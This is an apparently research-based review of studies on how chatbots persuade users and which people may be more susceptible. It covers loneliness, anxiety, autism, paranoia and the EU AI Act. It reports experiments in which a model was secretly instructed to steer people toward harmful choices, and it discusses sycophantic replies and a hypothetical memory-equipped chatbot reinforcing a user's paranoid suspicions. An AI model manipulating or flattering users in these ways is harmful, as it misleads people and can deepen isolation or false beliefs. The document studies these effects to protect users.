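Some of the trends in the DeepMind trial might have reversed if it had continued. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask people how connected to the model they felt, or how well understood, until the end of the first week, after five conversations. The ratings then fell by 1.7 points a week. Closeness could therefore rise for five days, as it did in the DeepMind trial, and then decline. But people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood, so trial length can't be the only reason the results differ. Timing can also distort comparisons between models. At the steady rate of decline that Kirk and colleagues estimated, a trial that stopped after five conversations would have found the warm models ahead in engagement by nine or ten points, more than twice their lead after twenty.

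We can also learn little from short daily sessions about people who talk with a chatbot for hours. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI have studied this group, which is discussed in a later section. The DeepMind trial was large enough to detect moderate average effects, but it could easily have missed effects as small as those of personalisation in the largest persuasion experiment. The participants also didn't choose when to use the chatbot or what to ask. A user who opens it after a quarrel may be in a very different state from someone completing a paid session on an assigned topic.

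By the last conversation, the memory held only a summary of little more than an hour of talk. An assistant that someone has used for a year might have notes on his job, health and friendships, including things he said in anger and no longer believes. If our user's first account of the quarrel is saved as a fact about his colleague, every later answer could be based on it, and he might take the chatbot's consistency as confirmation. None of these trials tested for that, because none compared the memory's contents with what had happened.

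## Which users have been measured to be more easily persuaded?

Researchers in these trials often checked whether traits such as trust in AI, enjoyment of hard thinking, knowledge and age predicted who changed their minds. Most of the links they found were weak, and some are hard to interpret because people with a certain trait may change their answers more often whether or not they use a chatbot.

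### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured people's general tendency to be persuadable alongside their responses to good and bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

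People learned to distrust an inaccurate model only if the researchers told them the correct answers as they went along. In one experiment with this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times persuaded 21% of people on the last question, while a model that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

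In three of the four experiments, the participants were undergraduates at one American university who completed a standard questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Within each experiment, their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher changed to the adviser's answer 3.9 percentage points more often. People one standard deviation above the average would therefore change about eight points more often than people one standard deviation below it.

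Most of the link came from one of the questionnaire's ten subscales, need for cognition, which measures enjoyment of effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it changed their answers 3.9 points less often, so this subscale alone predicted about as much as the whole questionnaire. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant link for any subscale was between need for cognition and changes in confidence. Its link with changes of answer narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent, information-dense model takes effort that people who dislike hard thinking may be less willing to make.

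That explanation is plausible, but people filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so those who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to describe themselves as easy to persuade. The analysis also combined right and wrong advice, so it shows that people who enjoy thinking were harder to persuade, but not that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

Knowing about the subject gave no detectable protection against persuasion. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability initially got more answers right, but the adviser persuaded them about as often as other students. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

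People's confidence in their particular answer mattered more than either trait. Jones and colleagues estimate that a model arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who started out 50% confident in the right answer, and 60% of those who started out 90% confident. Confidence reduced persuasion much less when people's original answer was wrong. The same person can therefore be easy to persuade on one question and hard to persuade on another, which limits how much any general trait can predict.

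### Positive attitudes to AI

Trust in AI may also make users easier to persuade. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies make people feel more in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. In a 2025 preprint, they tested whether these effects varied with people's traits, including age, gender, personality, use of AI and attitudes to it. They did this in two experiments, one that varied the chatbot's tone in imagined disputes and one in which people chatted live about real conflicts.

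The way Cheng and colleagues corrected their results implies that they ran 21 or 22 tests for each of six ratings in each experiment, or about 258 in all. They found 12 significant results at the usual 5% level, where about 13 would be expected if no trait made any difference.

Only one of the 12 remained statistically significant after the correction. In the imagined disputes, the effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right was 0.31 points larger for each extra point on a scale of positive attitudes to AI. The live chats did not clearly replicate this result (p = 0.08 before correction).

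The evidence that attitudes to AI matter is a little stronger than that suggests. The more people liked AI, the more sycophancy also reduced their willingness to repair the relationship, by an extra 0.21 points per point of attitude in the imagined disputes and 0.20 in the live chats. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction, but chance is less likely to produce such similar estimates in two separate groups of people. The pattern was noticed only after the fact, so a new study needs to confirm it.

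In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophancy had larger effects on people who thought the adviser was objective. This result came from the experiment in which they told some people a human had written the reply. But people can only judge an adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so finding the reply convincing may have led them to call the adviser objective, rather than the reverse.

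### Self-esteem, personality and age

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded an unusually wide range of traits, though in only 233 people. Participants imagined three situations in which they had to choose either a product, such as a fitness tracker, or a way to cope with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The chatbot either tried to help or had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option, and in some cases it also had a list of manipulation tactics.

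The hidden instruction had a large effect. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the manipulative chatbot, 59.6% with the one that also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

Traits predicted much less. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 personal and situational factors in two types of scenario, purchases and emotional problems. Two of the 54 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. People with lower self-esteem made worse choices about purchases (P = 0.03) but not about emotional problems. People with a stronger sense of obligation to others made better choices about emotional problems (P = 0.008), although one might have expected the opposite, because that trait came from a questionnaire meant to measure vulnerability to online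 deception. The Big Five personality traits, age, social support and a general tendency to resist pressure were not significant.

Sabour and colleagues also discuss some weaker associations. They say greater trust in AI led to more harmful purchases, but the P value was 0.09. They suggest that unemployed people chose worse than people in full-time work (P = 0.08), but this is based on the "other" work category, which included only 14 people in the purchase scenarios.

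Even the significant results don't show who is easier to manipulate. The researchers tested which traits went with worse choices across all three chatbots, including the helpful one. People with low self-esteem, for example, might choose worse after any conversation about fitness trackers. To find out whether manipulation affects them more, the researchers would have had to test whether the difference in choices between the manipulative and helpful chatbots was larger for them than for other people.

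Every chatbot in this study also had the participant's personality scores, and the manipulative ones were instructed to consider the weaknesses associated with those scores. If a chatbot can find a tactic that works on each kind of person, personality may no longer predict who gives in. The study can't test this because it had no chatbot without the scores for comparison.

Other evidence on age is also unclear. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political arguments moved people aged 46 or over more than younger people. In the study of imagined disputes, sycophancy raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less among older people, with the increase shrinking by about a quarter of a point for every ten years of age, but this result was not statistically significant after correction. The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, though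 both could be due to chance.

### How many people it takes to find a difference

Cheng and colleagues conclude in their preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not just vulnerable people. They note that its effects hardly changed when they adjusted for people's traits. But this adjustment shows only that differences in who was in each group don't explain the average effect. The effect could still be large for some people and small for others.

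Their tests for differences between people address this directly, but they would miss most differences of a realistic size. Suppose that a chatbot shifts opinions by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, and that half the participants talk with it while the rest do something else. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated effect, is then:

standard error of the average effect = 2 / √N

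A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. With 784 participants, the standard error is 2 / √784, or 0.071, and 2.8 times that is 0.2. So 784 participants are just enough to give a study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

Now suppose the researchers want to know whether the effect is larger in the half of the sample that trusts AI more. They have to estimate the effect in each half and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses only half the people, and the subtraction adds the uncertainty of one to that of the other:

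standard error of the difference = 4 / √N

When a study's sample is split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people. That is enough only if the difference is as large as the average effect, for example if the effect is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other. If the difference is half as large, as with effects of 0.25 and 0.15, the study needs four times as many people again, or 16 times the original sample.

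| What the study has to detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2 | 784 |
| Difference between two equal groups | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| Difference between two equal groups | 0.1 | 12,544 |
| Difference when one group is a tenth of the sample | 0.1 | About 34,800 |

Researchers need somewhat fewer participants if they use each person's exact trait score instead of splitting the sample in two, and more if they test many traits and correct for multiple comparisons, as Cheng and colleagues did.

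The live-chat experiment had 800 participants, and sycophancy lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by an average of 0.49 points. Based on the published margin of error, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in this effect between two equal-sized groups only if the difference was about 0.76 points or more. If sycophancy had lowered willingness by 0.7 points in one group and 0.3 in the other, the experiment would probably have missed the difference, even before any correction for multiple comparisons.

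By the same arithmetic, the positive findings are likely to be overestimates, as is the result of the small debate experiment on GPT-4 and personal details.

### People the studies leave out

Sabour and colleagues accepted only people who said they had no current physical or mental illness, because the manipulation might have distressed people who were ill. This was a reasonable precaution in an experiment that steers people towards blaming themselves, but it excluded the people of most interest. The results therefore can't show whether people who are ill are more easily persuaded, and a larger sample chosen the same way wouldn't help.

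Suppose a manipulative chatbot shifts 90% of people by 5 points and the remaining 10%, who have severe anxiety, by 15 points. The average shift across everyone is 6 points. If researchers exclude the anxious group, the average falls only to 5, and the remaining data cannot show that some people react three times as strongly.

Excluding people can also hide a more gradual relationship. If susceptibility rises steadily with anxiety, a study that leaves out the most anxious people covers a narrower range of scores, which makes the trend harder to tell apart from noise. Sabour and colleagues' finding that emotional stability made no difference therefore applies only to people who considered themselves well.

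Other studies miss these people in less obvious ways. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts for their live chats to avoid upsetting anyone, so they did not observe people in a serious crisis. They measured neuroticism but not whether participants had a mental health condition. The undergraduates who answered questions about billiard balls had little emotional stake in the answers, whatever their state of mind.

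### Making people warier

Even a reliable link between trust in AI and persuasion wouldn't show that trust was the cause. People who trust AI may also use it more, know less about its mistakes or have weaker opinions to begin with. Two recent projects avoided this problem by randomly selecting some participants to be made warier of AI.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control makes housing more affordable overall. They told the model to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data slanted towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading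 politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

The transcripts give some idea of why. People who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, but did not become noticeably more dismissive. This fits the proposal, described earlier, that AI persuades people partly because they don't bother to argue with it.

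*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. A politically neutral message told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may give only one side of an issue. People then talked with a model that usually argued against their view on housing or another political topic.

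The message reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), an average of percentages from many comparisons. On a 100-point scale, it reduced the change by about 2 points, while people who didn't see it moved by an average of about 8.4, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The message clearly helped, but because the two calculations weight the two experiments differently, the 48% estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general message.

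These experiments show that wariness can reduce persuasion. The role of general trust in AI is less clear, because the literacy message had no significant effect on that trust. People may have kept trusting AI for most purposes while becoming more careful in a conversation where they expected a sales pitch. The political warning did lower trust in AI chatbots, but only slightly (d = 0.10). A questionnaire about trust in AI may therefore fail to measure the wariness that protects people.

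People can also follow advice from an assistant they consider unreliable. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rated an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which they had felt unsure about.

Neither project tested how long the protection lasts, and a warning shown just before an argument may work better than one seen months earlier. Both warnings were also about the model's motives, whereas the pop-up in the study by Carrella and colleagues said that an advert's style matched the reader's personality. That pop-up made no clear difference to how persuasive people found the advert. Perhaps people are more sceptical of a speaker who wants something from them than of one who has only adjusted their tone.

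Resistance is also harmful when the chatbot is right. The people who argued back against GPT-4.1 kept more of their economic misconceptions, and politicians who call a chatbot biased could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that making people more discerning is harder than making them more sceptical. Their experiments can't show whether the message made people more discerning, since most of the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

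DiGiuseppe and Robison also checked whether their warning worked better on some people than on others. They found no sign that its effect depended on trust in AI, knowledge of the topic or strength of party feeling. Who responds to a warning is a separate question from who is easier to persuade without one, and answering it takes an even larger sample.

### Who counts as vulnerable in law

The European Union's AI Act defines vulnerability by age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, without reference to any of these measurements. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit these vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's recitals give people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people vulnerable because of their social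 or economic situation, and refer to a definition of disability that includes long-term mental impairments.

These groups hardly overlap with the traits that have shown some link to persuasion. Disliking effortful thinking, having a high opinion of AI or feeling unsure of an answer doesn't make someone vulnerable under this article, though the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques may still protect them.

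The experiments provide little evidence about the groups that Article 5(1)(b) names. The participants were adults, so the results don't cover children. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with a current mental illness, and their sample included too few people outside regular work to show much about economic hardship. Age is the only legal ground that several studies measured, and their results conflict.

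Despite this mismatch, the law may still protect the right people. The article's test covers harm as well as influence, while experiments on susceptibility measure only how much people are persuaded. A child or someone in severe debt may be no easier to persuade than anyone else and still lose far more by taking bad advice.

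## Why might people with social difficulties be more susceptible?

Few of the persuasion experiments described so far report separate results for people who are lonely, socially anxious, insecurely attached or autistic. There are plausible reasons why a chatbot might change these people's beliefs more than other people's, but they are supported mainly by theory, case reports and correlations. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) sets out several of these reasons as part of a model of belief amplification, in which user and chatbot each strengthen what the other has expressed.

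### Loneliness and isolation

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a gap between the social connection people want and the connection they feel they have. Isolation means having little contact with others. A lonely person may be more likely to see a chatbot as a person, and so give its opinion as much weight as a friend's. An isolated person has fewer people to check a belief with. For example, a friend of the user whose colleague took credit for his analysis may ask whether he had agreed to let her present it. If he has no friend to tell, he has only the chatbot's answer. Lonely and isolated people may also use a chatbot for longer and confide more in it.

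There is some evidence that people who want company see chatbots as more human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or to be in a control group. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But users who wanted to connect with others saw it as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The researchers did not randomly assign the wish to connect, so this part of the result is a correlation.

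It is less clear that seeing a chatbot as a person makes someone easier to persuade, and Dohnány and colleagues concede that direct evidence is limited. They cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which how much people changed their beliefs depended more on how intelligent the chatbot seemed to them than on how conscious it seemed. A lonely user who treats a chatbot as a friend may therefore be no easier to persuade than someone who sees it as a clever machine.

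Isolated people may be more susceptible because they lack someone to check their beliefs with, but this idea rests on theory and case reports. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, note that social isolation is common in the histories of people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. Nobody has compared these people systematically with similar users who stayed well. Most persuasion experiments couldn't have detected this effect, because they measured opinions before participants could talk to a friend.

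Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, tested more directly whether lonely people follow AI opinions, and found that they followed them less. In their experiment, 354 adults in South Korea made eight judgements, such as the length of a person's arm in a photograph. After each one they saw four opinions and could revise their answer. The numbers were the same for everyone, but some people saw them next to the logos of well-known AI services and others next to common Korean names. The researchers measured conformity by comparing how far a person's first and final answers were from the average opinion:

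conformity = (first distance − final distance) / (first distance + final distance)

Someone who moves from 3 to 5 when the average opinion is 7.2 reduces the distance from 4.2 to 2.2 and scores 2 / 6.4, or about 0.31. Someone who doesn't move scores zero.

People conformed more to AI opinions than to human ones overall. But for each extra point on the loneliness scale, conformity to AI was 0.06 lower (p = 0.002), and the result was similar for people who had felt excluded by others. Neither loneliness nor exclusion was clearly linked to conformity to human opinions. Lee and colleagues had expected exclusion to matter more for human opinions, because agreeing with people, unlike agreeing with an AI, can win their acceptance. That might explain why lonely people didn't conform to the AI more than others did, but it doesn't explain why they conformed less.

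Lee and colleagues write that exclusion "reduced" conformity, but they measured exclusion with a questionnaire, and lonelier people may also have differed in how much they trusted technology. The task showed participants four numbers beside a logo, so it also lacked the companionship someone might get from confiding in a chatbot every night. The result is evidence against the idea that lonely people will believe anything an AI tells them, but it provides little evidence about people who have come to rely on one.

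### Social anxiety

People with social anxiety fear being judged or rejected. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot removes this risk and makes no demands, so anxious people may come to prefer it to human company and lose chances to test their beliefs against other people's. They may also be more open with it and less defensive when it disagrees. These are hypotheses, and no experiment has tested whether a chatbot persuades socially anxious people more than others.

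*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a case that fits part of this account. A 30-year-old software developer, described as "somewhat socially anxious", began asking a chatbot for support with her marriage. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked less to her husband. The replies resembled what she wished he would say, and she became convinced that he was secretly writing them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less use of the chatbot.

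She was also sleeping badly, caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, and under pressure to return to a demanding job. Treuer and Incze say the case can't establish what caused her illness. Her false belief was about who wrote the messages, and nothing in the account suggests the chatbot had argued for it.

### Insecure attachment

Psychologists describe attachment as insecure when someone has lasting difficulty trusting that others will be there for them. Anxiously attached people seek a lot of reassurance, which a chatbot can give at any hour. Avoidantly attached people are uncomfortable relying on others, and may find it easier to confide in a chatbot, since they don't have to support it in return. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that both groups may respond more strongly to a chatbot that behaves like a companion.

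The evidence is correlational and concerns loneliness. In the month-long trial described below, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end, even after researchers adjusted for their initial loneliness. But a strong tendency to become attached is not the same as insecure attachment, and the trial did not measure whether their beliefs changed.

### Autistic traits

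Autism affects how people communicate and relate to others, and many people have some autistic traits without being autistic. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with these traits may be more likely to attribute human qualities to a chatbot and to replace difficult social situations with chatbot conversations. They cite earlier research for both suggestions but test neither. Neither suggestion implies poor judgement. Some autistic people may reasonably prefer written conversation because it has no facial expressions to interpret. If this leads them to use chatbots more, they may be exposed to more persuasive responses without being any easier to persuade.

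Experiments on influence by other people give little reason to expect autistic people to be more susceptible. *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* (Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 autistic adults with 30 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. In one task, participants rated T-shirts, saw ratings supposedly given by other people, and later rated the T-shirts again. Both groups moved towards the others' ratings by similar amounts. In another task, participants estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, saw an estimate supposedly made by others, and could then revise their own. Accurate answers earned a bonus. The autistic group moved less towards the others' estimates than the non-autistic group did.

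Nine of the autistic participants never changed an answer in 100 rounds, compared with one of the non-autistic participants, and without those nine the groups no longer differed. The nine's first estimates were about as accurate as other people's, so they probably understood the task. Sticking to their answers cost them money because the other estimates were informative, but it would protect them from a chatbot that was confidently wrong.

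Other studies have mostly found that autistic people are influenced about as much as non-autistic people, or less. In *Social Conformity in Autism*, 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic people were equally likely to change their answers in a memory test to match a group's mistakes. Both autistic and non-autistic participants followed answers they believed came from people more than answers they believed came from computer algorithms. *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* found that other people's preferences influenced both groups equally, and *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder* also found similar levels of influence. In *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*, autistic children followed other children's advice less consistently than non-autistic children did.

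Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that some autistic adults may outwardly go along with others to avoid standing out, while keeping their own opinion. They would presumably feel less need to do this with a chatbot. But none of these studies involved a conversation with a language model, so it is still unclear how autistic people respond to one.

### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on chatbots and social difficulties comes from a trial by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Of the 2,539 people recruited,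 981 finished.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could have come from holidays or the time of year. ChatGPT's memory was also on in every group, so the trial can't show whether personalisation mattered.

The table shows which participants fared worse, after adjusting for their initial scores. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4, socialising from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The rows use different units, so their values can't be compared with each other. A dash means Fang and colleagues highlight no significant link.

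| Characteristic | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | +0.11 | – | – |
| Avoiding one's own emotions | +0.07 | – | – |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | – | – | +0.12 |
| Trust in the chatbot | – | – | +0.13 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | – | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The researchers did not randomly assign any of these characteristics, and all the results except those for daily use are exploratory. They also asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so people may have come to trust the chatbot because they depended on it.

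Vulnerable people didn't always do worse. People who said that conflict with friends hurt them ended the month socialising more than others did. Among those who reported the most dependence early in the trial, people who used the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so those early scores may already reflect the chatbot's influence. By contrast, discussing personal topics led people who socialised little at the start to socialise even less.

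The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), added data from ordinary users. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and 4,076 users answered a survey. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a small minority showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

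An average across all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few people. But the surveys and conversations can't show whether heavy use of ChatGPT made people more emotional or whether people who were already more emotional used it more.

### Five conversations or forty

Suppose two people start 50 points away from a chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and each conversation closes 2% of the remaining gap for either person. One has a busy social life and talks with the chatbot five times a month. The other is lonely and talks with it 40 times a month. After a month, the first has moved 4.8 points closer to the chatbot's position and the second has moved 27.7.

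A survey at the end of the month would show that the lonely person had moved almost six times as far, even though the two are equally susceptible. If the sociable person were twice as susceptible, so that each conversation closed 4% of the gap, five conversations would still move them only 9.2 points.

The example is simplified, since real conversations vary and their effects fade, but differences in use can be even larger. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the lightest user averaged about one minute a day and the heaviest almost 28. Limiting use would protect someone who is overexposed, but an unusually susceptible person could still be misled in a single conversation.

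Loneliness explained little of the variation in how much people used ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start used it only slightly more (r = −0.09, less than 1% of the differences in use). Longer use was more strongly linked to a decline in socialising (r = −0.217, about 5% of the differences).

People who began with little social contact socialised slightly more on average by the end, although these two results might suggest they would socialise less. Phang and colleagues think this may be regression to the mean, in which people with unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between.

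### Which comes first?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. PsyPost describes a year-long study in which people answered questions every four months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who used them more tended to feel more isolated later. However, chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. The researchers asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but other changes in people's lives could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use.

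Case reports have the same problem. Treuer and Incze note that people in the early stages of psychosis may seek out a chatbot's company, in which case heavy use would be a sign of the illness and not its cause.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an experiment from the research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults. Half were randomly assigned to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. By the end, the chatbot group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the rest, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Because the groups were assigned at random, reverse causation can't explain these differences, but they don't show that lonely people were affected more than others.

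Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold chatbots in a four-week trial and found no effect of warmth on loneliness or social connection. Because both groups talked with an AI, the comparison could not show any effect of chatbot use in general.

### The benefits some lonely people report

Lonely people have good reasons to use chatbots. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments in which people who started out lonelier felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot, while an ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which the link between using AI companions and greater wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people.

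*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among those who used AI this way, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether using AI reduced loneliness or whether dependence increased it.

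Relief after a conversation may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to PsyPost, students who used the chatbot were in a better mood straight afterwards but finished the trial as lonely as those who kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that warm chatbots slightly lifted people's mood after each conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month.

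### Testing persuasion directly

Loneliness and emotional dependence are not measures of persuasion. Fang and colleagues' dependence scale covers distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Neither they nor Phang and colleagues measured whether people's opinions moved towards anything ChatGPT told them. A person can miss a chatbot and still ignore its advice, or accept a false claim the first time they use it without feeling any attachment to it.

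The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers slightly more direct evidence. Its measure of reliance combined whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher out of 100 than people assigned to politics, and the gap widened over the month. But this doesn't show that lonely people relied on the AI more, or that anyone's beliefs changed.

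To test whether social difficulties make people easier to persuade, researchers could recruit equal numbers of lonely and less lonely people and measure their views on an issue. They would randomly assign half of each group to a chatbot that argues for one side, and the other half to an equally friendly chatbot that discusses something else. They would also randomly assign people to have either five or forty conversations over a month. They would measure everyone's views again at the end of the month and some weeks later.

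Lonely people would be more susceptible if the arguing chatbot had a larger effect on them than on others after the same number of conversations. Comparing five conversations with forty would show the effect of exposure. Letting another group use the chatbot as often as they liked would show how much exposure lonely people choose. The same design would work for social anxiety, attachment and autistic traits.

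The arithmetic in the previous section implies that detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal groups would take about 12,500 people for each number of conversations tested. That is roughly the size of the French experiment.

Kirk and colleagues may already have data for a smaller test. Their participants completed a loneliness questionnaire at the start. About 1,000 of them then discussed policies with a model that argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Researchers could check whether warmth made the model more persuasive to lonelier people, but the sample would reliably reveal only a large difference, of about 0.35 standard deviations or more.

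Even a clear difference between lonely and less lonely people wouldn't prove that loneliness caused it. Researchers can't ethically make people lonely for months, but they could randomly give some lonely participants another person to text every day, as in the student trial. If the chatbot then persuaded those participants less than the others, that would be good evidence that human company offers some protection.

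## Why might people with heightened threat sensitivity be more susceptible?

People with heightened threat sensitivity notice signs of danger quickly and tend to read ambiguous events as hostile, so they may believe the worst explanation for what a colleague did even after hearing other explanations. A chatbot that fits its answers to that interpretation could strengthen their fear. Most of the evidence comes from people with delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that don't change when evidence conflicts with them, so it may not apply to people who merely worry.

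### A lunch without him

Suppose our user, who still thinks his colleague stole his analysis, hears that his team went out for lunch yesterday without inviting him. He had put the chance that the team wants to exclude him at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a missed invitation is three times as likely from people who want to exclude him as from people who don't, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. But if he can't imagine anyone simply forgetting him, he may treat it as nine times as likely, which raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

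Psychologists call this overmentalising, or seeing too much intention in other people's actions. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) links it to delusions and cites brain-imaging studies of paranoia, the unfounded belief that others mean one harm. People with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions and hallucinations, also tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. At 50%, such a person may consider the matter settled, while a more cautious person would wait to see whether the team asks him next week.

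Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with this bias may give new information too much weight relative to what they already believe. That alone should make a reassuring reply as persuasive to them as an alarming one, but confirmation bias may favour the alarming one, because people tend to prefer information that fits what they already suspect. Our user is more likely to ask a chatbot why his team is pushing him out than to ask how teams usually arrange lunches.

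A chatbot without memory might reply that somebody probably forgot to invite him, and suggest that he ask to join next time. A chatbot with memory may have a note that a colleague took credit for his work. It might tell him that his reaction makes sense and that, after what she did, the lunch could be part of a pattern. This answer fits his history and his mood, and nothing in it is obviously false. But the note came from him, so what looks like a second opinion only combines two of his own suspicions.

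The next morning, two people stop talking when he walks into the kitchen. A week earlier he would have ignored it. Now he tells the chatbot, which has three incidents to connect. He becomes short with everyone and eats at his desk, and after a while his colleagues really do stop inviting him. His belief has become partly true, and he may not realise that he helped cause this.

The team may have left him out on purpose from the start, in which case a chatbot that dismissed the idea would also be wrong.

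### The worrier who hopes he is wrong

An anxious person and a person with paranoia might ask a chatbot the same question for different reasons. The anxious person may hope the answer is no, and an agreeable chatbot that picked up on this hope would reassure him. The person with paranoia may want the chatbot to confirm what he already believes, and an agreeable chatbot would then feed his fear. The anxious person may therefore need protection from false reassurance, and the person with paranoia from having false fears confirmed.

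Reassurance can also do harm if the relief fades and the person keeps seeking more. Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to consider whether a supposed case of "AI psychosis" is really something else, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) with constant reassurance seeking. OCD involves intrusive thoughts and difficulty tolerating uncertainty, but someone with OCD may well doubt that their fear is justified.

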